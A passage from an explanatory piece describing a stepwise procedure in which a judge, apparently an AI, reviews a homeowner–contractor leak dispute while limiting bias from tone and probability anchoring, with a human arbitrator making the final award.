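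A written justification can't prove that tone had no effect, because judges often leave out what influenced them. The fresh run at step 5 limits that effect because its input doesn't include the original wording. Tone could still affect which omissions the judge reports at step 4, for example if it searches the confident party's submission more carefully. The arbitrator can reduce that risk by checking the other party's submission for omissions too.

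The fresh run now has some support for the homeowner's account of the route, but the concession covers only "a little water", and the case remains close.

The probabilities come last because numbers can bias a reader too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, each shown with a randomly assigned confidence score that supposedly came from a recognition system. Participants rated the candidate with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator. If the judge received "0.9" before the photograph, the number could affect how it described the photograph.

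At step 6, the judge receives the numbers each side gave: the contractor gave 0.9 to "Water would have come in that night even if the flashing had been sound," and the homeowner gave 0.6 to "The flashing was loose." Audits show that only 60% of the contractor's earlier claims at 0.9 were true. The homeowner has no track record. After adjusting for this, the numbers give the judge little reason to favor either side, and it recommends an inspection.

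The arbitrator, who has access to the whole file, can order the inspection before making the award. If an inspection is no longer possible, the arbitrator must decide how far the email and the contractor's concession meet the homeowner's burden of proof.
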